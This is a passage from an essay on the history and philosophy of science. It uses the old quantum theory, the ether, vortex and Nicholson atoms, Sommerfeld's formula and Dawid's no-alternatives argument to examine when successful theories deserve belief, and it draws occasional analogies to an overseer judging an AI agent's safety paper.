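Reactions on the Continent were slower and at first just as mixed. Paul Ehrenfest, in Leiden, wrote that he would have to give up physics if this was the way to reach the goal. Arnold Sommerfeld, in Munich, told Bohr in September 1913 that he was sceptical of atomic models in general but considered the calculation of the spectral constant a great feat. Interest in Germany grew after Johannes Stark discovered that an electric field splits spectral lines. Bohr's theory could help explain this effect, although Stark himself resisted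 the theory. By the end of 1915 Sommerfeld had begun to extend Bohr's theory, and his extension soon accounted for the fine structure of the hydrogen lines.

In *Spreading the gospel*, Kragh and Nielsen (2011) report that by the summer of 1915 physicists generally considered Bohr's theory superior to its rivals. This is a weaker judgement than belief, since the best available theory may still be false. German physicists acted on this judgement by working on the theory, and by 1918 it was much better known in Germany than in Britain. In Laudan's terms, they pursued the theory well before they had good reason to accept its foundations.

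Kragh and Nielsen also say that many who used the theory accepted its picture of the atom but ignored or denied the two assumptions behind it. According to Kragh's *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013), Bohr instead kept those assumptions, the stationary states and the rule for the frequency of light, but regarded his model of the atom as preliminary and began changing it at once. By about 1920 he had abandoned the flat rings of electrons he had first proposed for heavier atoms. The formula's success supported the picture and the assumptions together and could not show which of them was responsible for it.

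### Compton scattering and the last alternative to light quanta

Bohr never extended his own willingness to break with classical physics to light. In his Nobel lecture of December 1922 he said that light quanta were irreconcilable with interference. In the same month, the American physicist Arthur Compton reported that X-rays scattered by electrons come out with a longer wavelength than they had before. A classical wave would shake an electron at the wave's own frequency, and the electron would radiate at that frequency. Compton had at first looked for a wave explanation. He now treated the process as a collision between an electron and a light quantum that has momentum as well as energy, which gives

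increase in wavelength = (h / mc) × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle through which the X-ray turns. At 90 degrees the increase is 0.0024 nanometres. This is about 3 per cent of the wavelength of the X-rays Compton used, but only 0.0005 per cent of the wavelength of green light, which helps to explain why nobody had noticed it in optics.

Bohr, his assistant Hendrik Kramers and the young American John Slater published an alternative in 1924. They kept the view that light is a continuous wave but gave up the conservation of energy and momentum in single events. An electron would recoil only occasionally and at random, and the energy would balance only on average over many events. Compton had measured averages, so his results did not rule this out. Physicists disliked giving up strict conservation, but they could test the theory directly because it implied that a scattered X-ray and a recoiling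 electron need not appear together.

In Berlin, Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger used one counter for the scattered X-rays and another for the electrons, and recorded both on a moving strip of film. They counted how often both responded within a thousandth of a second, and in April 1925 they reported far more coincidences than the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater allowed. According to *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (2011), they put the chance of so many at 1 in 400,000 if the theory was right. If light quanta made that many coincidences almost certain, even someone who had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the theory should have ended with odds of 400 to 1 against it. Compton and Alfred Simon also followed individual collisions in a cloud chamber, where electrons leave visible tracks, and found that energy and momentum balanced in each one.

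These experiments came close to a decisive test of the 1924 theory, but they did not explain interference. Slater returned to his original idea of a wave that guides light quanta, which Bohr and Kramers had talked him out of. According to Boya's polemical 2001 lecture, *Rejection of the Light Quantum*, Bohr gave up his theory of energy without accepting the light quantum. Boya also repeats evidence that Kramers had worked out Compton's effect himself by 1921, and that Bohr argued with him until he dropped it. If that is true, Bohr's doubts did more harm than Millikan's, because Bohr discouraged a colleague from pursuing light quanta, while Millikan spent years testing their consequences despite not believing in them.

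### The failure on helium

Nicholson's test eventually defeated the old quantum theory. Bohr's first model of ordinary helium had two electrons on opposite sides of one circular orbit. The nucleus, with a charge of 2, attracts each electron, while the other electron, twice as far away, repels it with a quarter of the force that a unit charge at the nucleus would exert. Each electron therefore moves as if the nucleus had a charge of 1.75. Removing hydrogen's electron takes 13.6 electronvolts, so removing both of helium's should take

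2 × 1.75² × 13.6 = 83.3 electronvolts

The measured value is 79.0, so the error is about 5 per cent. This was encouraging for a first attempt, but the error for the first electron alone is larger, at 17 per cent. Removing the second electron takes 54.4 electronvolts, which leaves a predicted 28.9 for the first, compared with a measured 24.6.

Physicists expected more elaborate electron orbits to give more accurate results, and Kramers, Max Born, Wolfgang Pauli, Werner Heisenberg and John Van Vleck all tried them in the early 1920s. *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) describes the disappointment when none of these orbits improved on Bohr's first result. The results for helium's higher energy states were much worse. Born and Heisenberg concluded in 1923 that a consistent calculation "leads to wrong values for the energy terms" (quoted in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*,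 2025).

The failure could not be blamed on a neglected detail such as the motion of the nucleus. A more careful calculation had removed the discrepancy for ionised helium, but for ordinary helium, more careful calculations left the discrepancy in place or increased it. More careful calculation did improve the results of the new quantum mechanics, which Heisenberg began in 1925 and Erwin Schrödinger developed in another form in 1926. Its simplest estimate for helium was also about 5 per cent off, according to *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007), but the next method brought the error below 2 per cent. The first estimates alone would have given physicists no reason to prefer either theory.

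By 1923, physicists were justified in trusting Bohr's formula for atoms with one electron, but they had good reason to distrust his orbits for atoms with two. Similarly, an overseer reading the agent's safety paper has to separate the measurements on small models from the explanation of why the training method works, because accurate measurements may not test that explanation.

Quantum mechanics kept Bohr's stationary states and his rule for the frequency of light, and it reproduced his formula for hydrogen, but it dropped the electron orbits. The physicists who had accepted the orbits while ignoring Bohr's assumptions had relied on the part of his theory that turned out to be false.

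## Which theories met the same criteria and turned out false?

Atomic theory, continental drift and energy quanta are famous largely because they turned out to be right, which makes them a poor sample for judging the appraisal criteria. Suppose nine out of ten true theories made successful novel predictions. If nine out of ten false theories did so as well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a successful prediction is no evidence that the theory is true. If only one in ten false theories did, the ratio is 9, and a successful prediction multiplies the odds that the theory is true by nine. Historians can find out which figure is closer only by studying theories that failed.

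This selection problem also affects how we judge scientists. In an essay that followed his interview with Nielsen, Dwarkesh Patel argues that science needs people who defend an idea for decades against the evidence. His example is William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and purer samples and better measurements did not bring it to a whole number. Almost a century later, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights, each close to a whole number. Prout's defenders now look farsighted, but the astronomers who kept looking for Vulcan were also stubborn, and they were wrong.

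The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks that evidence rarely misleads a whole scientific community into believing something radically false, and he calls such examples "key, if rare" (Vickers 2018). He may be right, but nobody can tell from the best-known examples. Historians and philosophers also picked out the four theories below for being striking, so these theories show how a criterion can fail, but not how often.

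### The light-carrying ether

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition on diffraction, the bending of light around edges, with a theory that light is a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, preferred the theory that light is a stream of particles, and he found a consequence of Fresnel's theory that seemed absurd. Every point on the edge of a small round disc is equally far from the centre of its shadow, so waves from all around the edge should arrive there in step and reinforce each other, making a bright spot. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

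Physicists assumed that Fresnel's waves travelled in the ether. The medium could not be air, because Robert Boyle had found in the seventeenth century that light crosses a vacuum and sound does not, as Nielsen recounts on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Fresnel also used the ether to predict how fast light travels through moving water. He assumed that the ether inside a transparent substance is n² times as dense as outside, where n is the factor by which the substance slows light, and that the substance carries only the excess along with it. The excess is a fraction 1 − 1/n² of the ether inside, which gives

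speed of light in moving water = c/n + v × (1 − 1/n²)

where v is the speed of the water. For water n is 1.33, so light should gain about 43 per cent of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851 by sending one beam with a current of water and another against it, then letting them interfere. The fringes moved by 0.23 of their spacing. Fresnel's formula predicted 0.20, whereas water that carried all its ether along would have given 0.46.

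In the 1860s Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves from purely electrical and magnetic measurements, and it matched the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the laboratory in the late 1880s. By then the wave theory with its ether was accurate and broad in scope, several of its novel predictions had been confirmed, and its accounts of optics and electricity agreed.

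Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless use the ether as an example of poor scientific judgement, saying that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it "despite the lack of supporting evidence". That is wrong as it stands. It would be fairer to say that the evidence supported the wave behaviour of light much better than it supported a material medium. Nobody had isolated any ether, and it needed strange properties. Experiments on polarisation had shown that light vibrates sideways, which waves can do inside a solid but not inside a fluid. The ether therefore seemed to have to be solid, yet the planets moved through it without slowing down. George Stokes suggested that it might be like pitch, which is stiff under rapid vibrations and yields to slow movements. Wegener later gave Jeffreys the same kind of answer about the Earth's interior, and in his case it happened to be right.

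The ether is a better example for Bowkis and colleagues' argument when its history is told accurately. An overseer who requires evidence can reject a claim that has none, but she would have accepted the ether because there was evidence for it.

### The ether after 1887

Many accounts say that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley ended belief in the ether in 1887. They were looking for an ether wind, the flow of ether past the moving Earth. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths about 11 metres long and recombined them. The Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the fringes by

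2 × 11 m × (1/10,000)² / (5.5 × 10⁻⁷ m) = 0.4 of their spacing

In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the shift in interference fringes that an ether wind should cause, and found less than a twentieth of the predicted amount. Michelson had tried a version of the experiment in 1881, but other physicists found mistakes in it. The 1887 result persuaded many leading physicists that there was no ether wind to detect.

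George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently tried to keep the ether by proposing that objects moving through it contract along their direction of motion. For the Earth's speed the contraction is about one part in 200 million, just enough to hide the ether wind. Lorentz later developed the equations that special relativity still uses to relate the measurements of observers moving at different speeds, but he thought only an observer at rest in the ether was truly at rest. Einstein dropped the ether in 1905. He later said he was not sure whether he had known of the 1887 experiment at the time.

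Most physicists gave up the ether because of a theory that could do without it, which came nearly ninety years after Fresnel's bright spot. Some never gave it up. Dayton Miller was still looking for the ether wind on Mount Wilson in the 1920s, and in 1925 Oliver Lodge called the ether "the living garment of God".

### Kelvin's vortex atoms

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a theory of matter that attracted some of the best physicists in Britain, although it had hardly any predictions to support it, unlike the ether. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that in a fluid without friction, a vortex ring can never break up and nothing can create a new one. Kragh's *The Vortex Atom* (2002) describes how Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him smoke rings in January 1867. Within weeks Thomson told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that atoms were vortex rings in a perfect fluid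 filling all space.

The idea explained a lot with few assumptions. Helmholtz's theorem implied that the atoms would be permanent, so Thomson no longer had to assume what he called infinitely rigid pieces of matter. Rings vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element gives off its own colours. Sodium has a double yellow line, so Thomson suggested that its atom was two linked rings. Maxwell admired the theory because it used "nothing but matter and motion" and no forces invented to fit the facts. Tait liked it partly because it implied that only a creator could have made the rings.

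The vortex theory came closest to a numerical test in chemistry. In 1882 J. J. Thomson, who was not related to William, calculated that up to six equal vortices could circle stably in a ring but seven could not. As Baily explains, he linked the number of vortices in an atom to its combining power. He pointed out that chemists knew of no gas in which one atom of an element was combined with more than six of another. This matched what chemists already knew, so it was not a novel prediction. The match also did not last, because chemists later made iodine heptafluoride, a gas with seven fluorine atoms around one of iodine.

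No experiment refuted the vortex atom theory. In 1873 Maxwell was already complaining that work on it was slow because the mathematics was extremely hard. William Thomson tried for years to prove that a simple ring would be stable, and eventually decided that it would not. Most researchers had dropped the theory by about 1890, though Kragh follows it until about 1898. In Kuhn's terms, it had simplicity, scope and consistency with mechanics for more than twenty years, but almost no accuracy. Those virtues justified working on the theory but were weak grounds for believing it. Helmholtz, whose theorem had prompted the theory, never took it up.

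### Nicholson's atom

The British physicist John Nicholson, who later demanded that Bohr's theory explain ordinary helium, got much better numerical results than Kelvin. The light of nebulae and of the Sun's corona, its thin outer atmosphere, contained lines that no known element produced. In November 1911 he began to attribute them to elements simpler than any on Earth, including "nebulium" and "coronium". In his theory, each atom was a ring of electrons around a small, heavy nucleus and gave off light when the electrons oscillated about their path. According to McCormmach's encyclopedia entry *Nicholson, John William*, the theory accounted for most of the lines with impressive accuracy. It also predicted a new nebular line, which astronomers soon observed.

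In June 1912 Nicholson added Planck's constant. For an electron of mass m circling at speed v and radius r,

kinetic energy / revolutions per second = ½mv² / (v / 2πr) = π × mvr

Planck's constant is a ratio of energy to frequency, so applying it to an atom gives a rule about the angular momentum, mvr. Nicholson found that the angular momentum in his model atoms was always a whole number times h/2π, and concluded that it "can only rise or fall by discrete amounts". Jeong, Yin and Datta (2013) quote these words in *Quantization of the Atom plus Attempting to Answer Heilbron & Kuhn* as the first statement of the idea. Bohr read Nicholson's papers late in 1912, and they helped him see that his own atom needed more than one energy state.

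None of Nicholson's new elements exists. In 1927 Ira Bowen showed that the nebulium lines come from oxygen that has lost two electrons, and physicists later traced the bright green line of coronium to iron that has lost thirteen. According to *Analysis of the Jun Ishiwara's "The universal meaning of the quantum of action"* (2017), physicists had already set Nicholson's atom aside after the First World War in favour of the theory of Bohr and Sommerfeld.

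Nicholson's theory had warning signs. In his first two papers he had to take the size and speed of each ring from the observed lines, and every quantity a theorist can adjust makes a close match more likely even if the theory is false. *Textbook myths about early atomic models* (2022) points out that the atom was also mechanically unstable and could not produce hydrogen's Balmer lines. Nicholson also kept changing the properties of nebulium. He first gave it an atomic weight of about 1.6. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), which calls some of his results bizarre, notes that he spent fourteen pages of a 1918 paper on mathematics that made it 1.31.

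By the end of 1913, a careful physicist could already see that Bohr's evidence was better than Nicholson's matches. Bohr had calculated the hydrogen spectrum from constants measured elsewhere, and had explained Fowler's ratio of 4.0016 without adjusting any parameters. Patel's claim that it is almost impossible to tell beforehand which research programmes will succeed therefore seems too strong for the choice between Nicholson and Bohr. In the summer of 1912, though, Nicholson had a detailed theory, close agreement with observation, a successful prediction and no rival that did as well.

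### Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula

Under a good spectroscope, many of hydrogen's lines turn out to be groups of lines very close together. This is called fine structure, and Bohr's circular orbits could not explain it. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld let the electron move in ellipses as well. An electron in an elongated orbit speeds up near the nucleus, and relativity then changes its energy slightly. To a very good approximation he found

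energy = −(13.6 eV / n²) × [1 + (α² / n²) × (n/k − 3/4)]

Here n is Bohr's orbit number, k is a whole number from 1 to n that gives the shape of the orbit, and α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. For n = 2, the two possible shapes differ in energy by 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts, which splits hydrogen's red line by about 0.016 nanometres. The differences are sixteen times as large in ionised helium, where Friedrich Paschen's 1916 measurements agreed with Sommerfeld's predictions.

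Quantum mechanics replaced Sommerfeld's ellipses within about ten years. The electron has no definite orbit, and it has a property called spin that Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Yet the relativistic theory of the electron that Paul Dirac published in 1928 gave Sommerfeld's exact formula, with only the meaning of k changed. BSPS's *Sommerfeld's Miracle* quotes the physicist Ralph Kronig, who in 1960 called this agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

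Sommerfeld got the right splitting partly because two of his mistakes cancelled: he used orbits instead of waves, and he left out spin. Replacing the orbits with waves, while keeping relativity and still omitting spin, makes the n = 2 splitting 8/3 times the correct value. Adding spin then gives Sommerfeld's value again. A physicist who had corrected only one of the mistakes would have got a worse answer, and might well have concluded that the orbits were real.

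### Laudan's argument from past failures

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are probably at least roughly true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. In 1981 Laudan replied with a list of successful theories that were not even roughly true, including those of the ether, phlogiston and caloric (a fluid that heat was thought to consist of). He argued that there would be fewer such theories if success were a reliable sign of truth. Other philosophers have gone further and inferred that today's successful theories will probably turn out false too.

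Laudan's list of successful but false theories is less damaging than it looks, because it too has a selection problem. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 50 are true. If 90 per cent of the true theories and 5 per cent of the false ones make successful novel predictions, 45 true theories and about 48 false ones will succeed. More than half of the successful theories are then false, but success is still strong evidence of truth, because a true theory is 18 times as likely to succeed as a false one. To show that success is a poor guide to truth, Laudan would need to know how many false theories never succeeded, and hardly anyone records those.

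*Small-r realism* (2026), a draft book chapter, raises a different objection, that the argument dismisses the evidence for current theories without looking at it. The chapter compares science to a twenty-year-old who concludes every morning that today will not be her last day. On average she will be right 20,318 times and wrong once, and the one error does not make her reasoning bad. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks past failures discredit all of science. But the comparison takes its low error rate from life tables, and there are no equivalent data on how often theories fail.

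### Did the parts that did the work survive?

Most realists now make the narrower claim that a false theory can succeed because some parts of it are true, and that only the parts needed to derive its successes have to survive. Lyons, in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, calls this deployment realism and considers it the most influential version of the view, though he argues against it.

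The bright spot fits it perfectly. Poisson's calculation needed waves that add and cancel, and physicists still calculate diffraction in much the same way. It did not matter what the waves were travelling in. Fresnel's formula for moving water is harder to explain. He got the factor 1 − 1/n² from the density of the ether, so the false part of the theory did the work. The formula survived because relativity gives it too. Einstein's rule for adding the speeds c/n and v is

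(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(nc)) ≈ c/n + v × (1 − 1/n²)

when v is small. A realist can say that Fresnel only needed this rule, but he did not have it, and nothing in his derivation resembles it.

The vortex atom theory had no predictive success to explain, so it does not test the reply. Its failure supports the realists' usual practice of giving novel predictions much more weight than elegance.

Nicholson's theory is a worse problem for realists than it first appears, because they cannot explain its success by the fact that angular momentum really is quantised. Scerri (2021), in a book chapter on how so inconsistent a theory could do so well, calls it wrong in almost every respect. Quantisation is the obvious exception, but Nicholson was matching spectral lines, and had predicted the new one, before he brought in Planck's constant. He noticed the quantisation in atoms he had already fitted, so it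 cannot explain why the fits were good. He got the matches from rings of oscillating electrons in elements that do not exist. Atoms do have a nucleus, as he assumed, but that alone would not give the right lines. The most likely explanation is that he had enough freedom to fit the lines, and some luck with the prediction.

*Nicholson's wrong theories and the advancement of chemistry* (Oxford University Press, 2014) suggests that we should not call such theories right or wrong, since science, like evolution, keeps what is useful. This view helps scientists decide which ideas to pursue, but not whether nebulium exists. Bohr could use an idea from Nicholson without believing in nebulium.

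Philosophers disagree most about Sommerfeld. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers (2010) thought that explaining Sommerfeld's success by the truth of his assumptions was "almost certainly impossible", but in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* he later argued that realists can explain it. Realists can point out that Sommerfeld and Dirac both applied relativity to an electron attracted by a nucleus, and both sorted its states by whole numbers. But Sommerfeld calculated his energies from the orbits, so to say that his success didn't depend on them, one has to replace his derivation with one that nobody could have written in 1916.

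So the reply works well for the bright spot but needs a lot of hindsight elsewhere. *Small-r realism* argues more generally that there seems to be no way to identify the indispensable parts of a theory when someone first proposes it. Maxwell, for example, wrote in an encyclopedia article that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets. Physicists later discarded that part of his theory.

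The objection goes a little too far. In 1889 Henri Poincaré wrote that it hardly mattered to physicists whether the ether existed, and that they would probably discard it one day as useless. He could see that the equations of optics did not depend on what the ether was made of. An overseer can sometimes check the agent's safety paper in the same way. If the paper's forecasts about small models follow just as well without the assumption that training made those models honest, then accurate forecasts are no evidence for that assumption. This check would have been less useful for Fresnel's formula, because its derivation did depend on the ether, which Fizeau's experiment seemed to confirm.

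## Can a lack of rivals count as evidence for a theory?

Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed in the ether, partly because they could not see how light could be a wave without something to travel in. Physicists who correctly thought that molecules cause Brownian motion also had no rival explanation, once Gouy had tested the others. The philosopher Richard Dawid holds that a lack of rivals can be evidence for a theory, even though it is a fact about the search for theories and not about anything the theory describes. He calls judging theories by facts about the research process meta-empirical assessment. He developed it largely to explain why many physicists trust string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces of nature that nobody has been able to test.

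### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments that can support a theory before anyone has tested its predictions. The no alternatives argument is that a theory gains support when scientists have looked hard and for a long time for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. The argument from unexpected explanatory connections is that a theory gains support when scientists developed it to solve one problem and then found that it also explains others. The meta-inductive argument is that if earlier theories in the field that met certain conditions have tended to succeed when tested, a new theory that meets them will probably succeed too.

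Dawid uses these arguments to raise the probability that a theory is viable. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a certain range, such as up to a certain energy. He avoids the word "true" because physicists rely on some theories that they know cannot be strictly true, such as the standard model of particle physics, which leaves out gravity.

All three arguments support a theory indirectly, by supporting the hypothesis that very few possible theories fit the existing data and still differ in their predictions within the range. If few such theories exist, a search for rivals will probably fail. Scientists in such a field will also pick the right theory fairly often, so their theories will tend to pass tests. And if there are many more problems than possible theories, each theory has to solve several problems on average.

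Dawid admits that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may have failed to find rivals because they were not clever or diligent enough. A theory may explain several problems only because the problems share a deeper connection, in which case another theory could explain them all just as well. A new theory may also differ too much from earlier ones for their success to count in its favor. But the arguments can make up for each other's weaknesses. A lack of cleverness might explain why a field has found no rivals, but it would not explain why the field's theories keep passing their tests. Dawid thinks that substantial support requires at least two of the arguments together. He also says that no theory in any science has ever been conclusively established in this way.

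Dawid does not give the same status to elegance or to the gut feelings of famous physicists. Nobody has a clear measure of either, and judging a theory's beauty involves no observation of anything outside the theory. Kelvin's theory of vortex atoms was beautiful but wrong. Dawid's arguments at least start from factual claims that could be false, such as the claim that scientists really looked for a rival.

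### The theorem about failed searches

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can support a theory. They count something as a rival only if it meets the accepted theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes different predictions for some future experiments. Two theories that always make the same predictions count as one, so the hypothesis that everything merely behaves as if there were molecules is not a rival to molecules. Versions of a theory that differ only in the value of some parameter also count as one. The proof needs five assumptions:

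1. Once you know how many rivals exist, learning that the search failed tells you nothing more about whether the theory is viable.
2. The difficulty of finding rivals, which includes the scientists' skill and resources, does not depend on how many rivals exist.
3. Having more rivals to find never makes a search more likely to fail, and a harder problem never makes it less likely to fail.
4. Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be viable.
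5. There are at least two possible numbers of rivals, neither with zero probability, such that the smaller number makes both a failed search and a viable theory more likely.

It follows that the theory is more likely to be viable after a failed search than before it. For each pair of possible numbers of rivals, the proof calculates how much more likely the theory is to be viable, and the search to fail, with the smaller number than with the larger. It multiplies these two differences by each other and by the probabilities of the two numbers. None of the products can be negative and at least one is positive, so viability and a failed search are positively correlated. The result holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as this is not certain.

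Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept this kind of support. The last assumption does contain most of the conclusion, but people accept that assumption about ordinary searches. Someone who has looked for her keys in the kitchen without finding them has some reason to think they are elsewhere, and a better reason if she looked properly.

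The assumption that a failed search has no other bearing on the theory is more doubtful. Scientists who are bad at thinking of rivals may also have been bad at choosing the original theory. If so, their failure to find rivals is partly a sign of poor judgement, which should lower confidence in the theory they chose. The theorem excludes this possibility because it allows the scientists' skill to affect the search but not the choice of theory.

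### How much a failed search is worth

The theorem shows that the probability rises, but not by how much. Suppose a theory has either no rivals or four, and both cases are equally likely. If there are four, the theory is as likely as each rival to be right, so its chance is one in five. Before any search, the probability that it is right is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.6

Scientists then look for rivals and find none. If there are no rivals, this was bound to happen. If there are four, let m be the chance that the search misses them all. By Bayes' rule, the odds that there are no rivals rise from 1 to 1/m, which gives

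probability that the theory is right = (1 + m/5) / (1 + m)

The result depends heavily on how good the search was:

| Search that found no rivals | Chance of missing four rivals (m) | Probability that the theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.60 |
| One poor search | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Ten independent poor searches | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| One good search | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Ten good searches with the same blind spot | 0.5 | 0.73 |
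| Ten independent good searches | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Ten independent poor searches provide slightly less evidence than one good search, while ten good searches with the same blind spot provide exactly as much as one, because they all find a rival or all miss it. An overseer who asks ten copies of one AI model to look for rivals could easily have this problem. Real groups of scientists are only partly independent. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that all of them share an assumption that hides the rivals, m cannot fall below 0.1, and the theory's probability cannot rise above 0.93, however many of them search.

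Usually nobody knows how good the search was. Suppose it was equally likely to have been good or poor. Finding no rivals then raises the probability of the theory from 0.60 to 0.66, but it raises the probability that the search was poor by a slightly larger proportion, from 0.50 to 0.57. Dawid and colleagues concede the general point that a failure to find rivals may support the claim that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the theory.

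The example also starts with a generous probability of one half that there are no rivals. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that a failed search can be strong evidence only if the starting probabilities for the number of rivals are implausible. If instead every number of rivals from zero to nine is equally likely, and the search is as good at spotting each rival as the good search above, the theory's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.41. The theory is still more likely to be wrong than right.

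Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the field's record. Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of rivals from similar theories that scientists have already tested, as a statistician might estimate a new machine's fault rate from the records of similar machines. They describe this method only as a sketch, and it requires knowing which earlier theories are similar enough and how often they failed.

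### Atoms and the Higgs particle

Most nineteenth-century scientists thought that nobody could discover an unobservable object, but this view had changed by the early twentieth century. In *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism*, Dawid (2020) connects the change to arguments like his own, which he thinks had become an unstated part of what scientists meant by confirmation. Ruiz de Olano, Dawid and McCoy summarise this reading in *Non-Empirical Physics from a Historical Perspective*. On their account, Perrin's experiments were not enough by themselves, and supporters of atoms used all three arguments to convince their opponents that nobody could explain the results another way.

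This fits part of the history well. Dalton proposed atoms to explain combining weights, and they later helped to explain isomers, the viscosity of gases and the jittering of grains in water, all unexpected connections. A lack of rivals also helps with Salmon's problem that nobody can calculate what the catchall hypothesis predicts. To conclude from Perrin's measurements that molecules exist, a scientist had to think it unlikely that some unknown theory would give the same values of Avogadro's number.

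But the connections with isomers and gases did not convince Ostwald, who accepted atoms only after the measurements. Dawid's arguments therefore help explain why the measurements were so persuasive, but the history of atoms gives little reason to think the arguments could have replaced them.

The Higgs mechanism is a better example of a theory that physicists trusted before they could test it. It explains how elementary particles can have mass without spoiling the symmetries on which the standard model depends. From the 1980s, particle physicists argued that no other theory of the same general kind could account for the data, and they strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a Higgs particle, which it did in 2012. Dawid and colleagues point out that physicists had trusted the general mechanism rather than any detailed version of it. They did not know whether there would be one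 Higgs particle or several, or whether it would be elementary or made of smaller parts.

Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, gives a good reason for this trust. The standard model had already passed many tests, and without something like the Higgs mechanism it could not have been both consistent and accurate. Wolf makes the same argument about gravitational waves, which follow directly from general relativity. Physicists searched for them for decades without success, but anyone who doubted they existed also had to doubt a theory that had passed its other tests. In both cases the earlier successes bore directly on the untested claim, which was not just another theory from a successful field.

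### String theory

Physicists can treat the other forces as exchanges of point-like particles, but when they treat gravity this way, their calculations produce infinities that they cannot remove. String theory avoids these infinities by replacing the points with tiny strings, whose different vibrations appear to us as different particles. Its distinctive effects probably occur at energies many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of present experiments, and after more than three decades of work physicists did not understand the theory well enough to derive specific predictions from it.

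String theory's best support comes from unexpected connections. Physicists found that one of the string's vibrations behaves like the graviton, the particle that would carry the force of gravity. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the possible internal states of certain black holes in string theory and so explained their entropy, which had long been puzzling. Early string theorists also calculated the number of dimensions the theory needed in three independent ways and got 26 each time. The philosopher Elena Castellani, whose work Ruiz de Olano and colleagues describe, compares this agreement with Perrin's thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number.

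The comparison makes string theory look better supported than it is. Perrin's routes began with measurements, whereas the routes to 26 dimensions were all calculations about the same theory. The agreement among those calculations was good evidence that the theory needs 26 dimensions but weak evidence that the world has them, and later versions of the theory need only ten.

String theory has no rivals only under certain assumptions. According to Wolf, it may be the only way to extend the principles of particle physics to all four forces. But those principles might need to change at very high energies. Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, which aims at a quantum theory of space and time without unifying the forces. He says its supporters think it is "the only game in town" under their own assumptions. In the terms of the theorem, the two groups have chosen different constraints on a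 theory, and each finds no rivals because its constraints exclude the other's theory.

The meta-inductive argument relies on the standard model, which physicists developed with similar methods and then confirmed. The philosopher Cristin Chall objects that this counts the same evidence twice. Any successor has to reproduce the standard model's successes, so they should not count again as support for string theory. Dawid answers that the success of a research field is a separate fact, which neither theory predicts. He seems to be right, since a theory's agreement with old data and the reliability of the people who built it are different kinds of evidence. But their reliability at particle collider energies may not carry over to energies many orders of magnitude higher. Dawid worries that physicists may be much worse at judging possible alternatives in such a difficult field, and he relies on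 the unexpected connections to show that they understand it well enough.

In *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, the historian van Dongen (2021) doubts that general relativity is an example of a theory that physicists trusted for lack of alternatives and later confirmed. Einstein was checking his equations against Mercury's orbit while he worked, and other theories of gravity were in circulation. If the most famous successes were guided by data, they are weak evidence of how often physicists succeed without data.

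### Cosmic inflation

According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded exponentially for a brief period very early in its history. Unlike string theory, inflation has relevant data, but it has not yet been conclusively tested. The argument from unexpected connections is stronger for inflation than for string theory, because Alan Guth was studying what certain particle theories would imply for the early universe when he noticed that rapid expansion would solve two known puzzles.

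One puzzle is that the radiation left over from the hot early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, 2.73 degrees above absolute zero, with variations of about one part in 100,000. This is hard to explain without inflation, because most of the regions the radiation comes from could never have influenced each other. If inflation happened, those regions were once close enough to reach the same temperature. The other puzzle is that space is nearly flat on the largest scales. Without inflation, any slight curvature would have grown quickly, so the early universe must have had almost exactly the right density to be this flat today. Inflation stretches space until it is nearly flat, almost regardless of its initial curvature.

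Physicists soon found that inflation would also magnify tiny quantum fluctuations into the differences in density from which galaxies later formed. They predicted the statistical pattern of these differences long before satellites measured it. This is a novel prediction in the ordinary sense, so part of the support for inflation does not depend on Dawid's argument.

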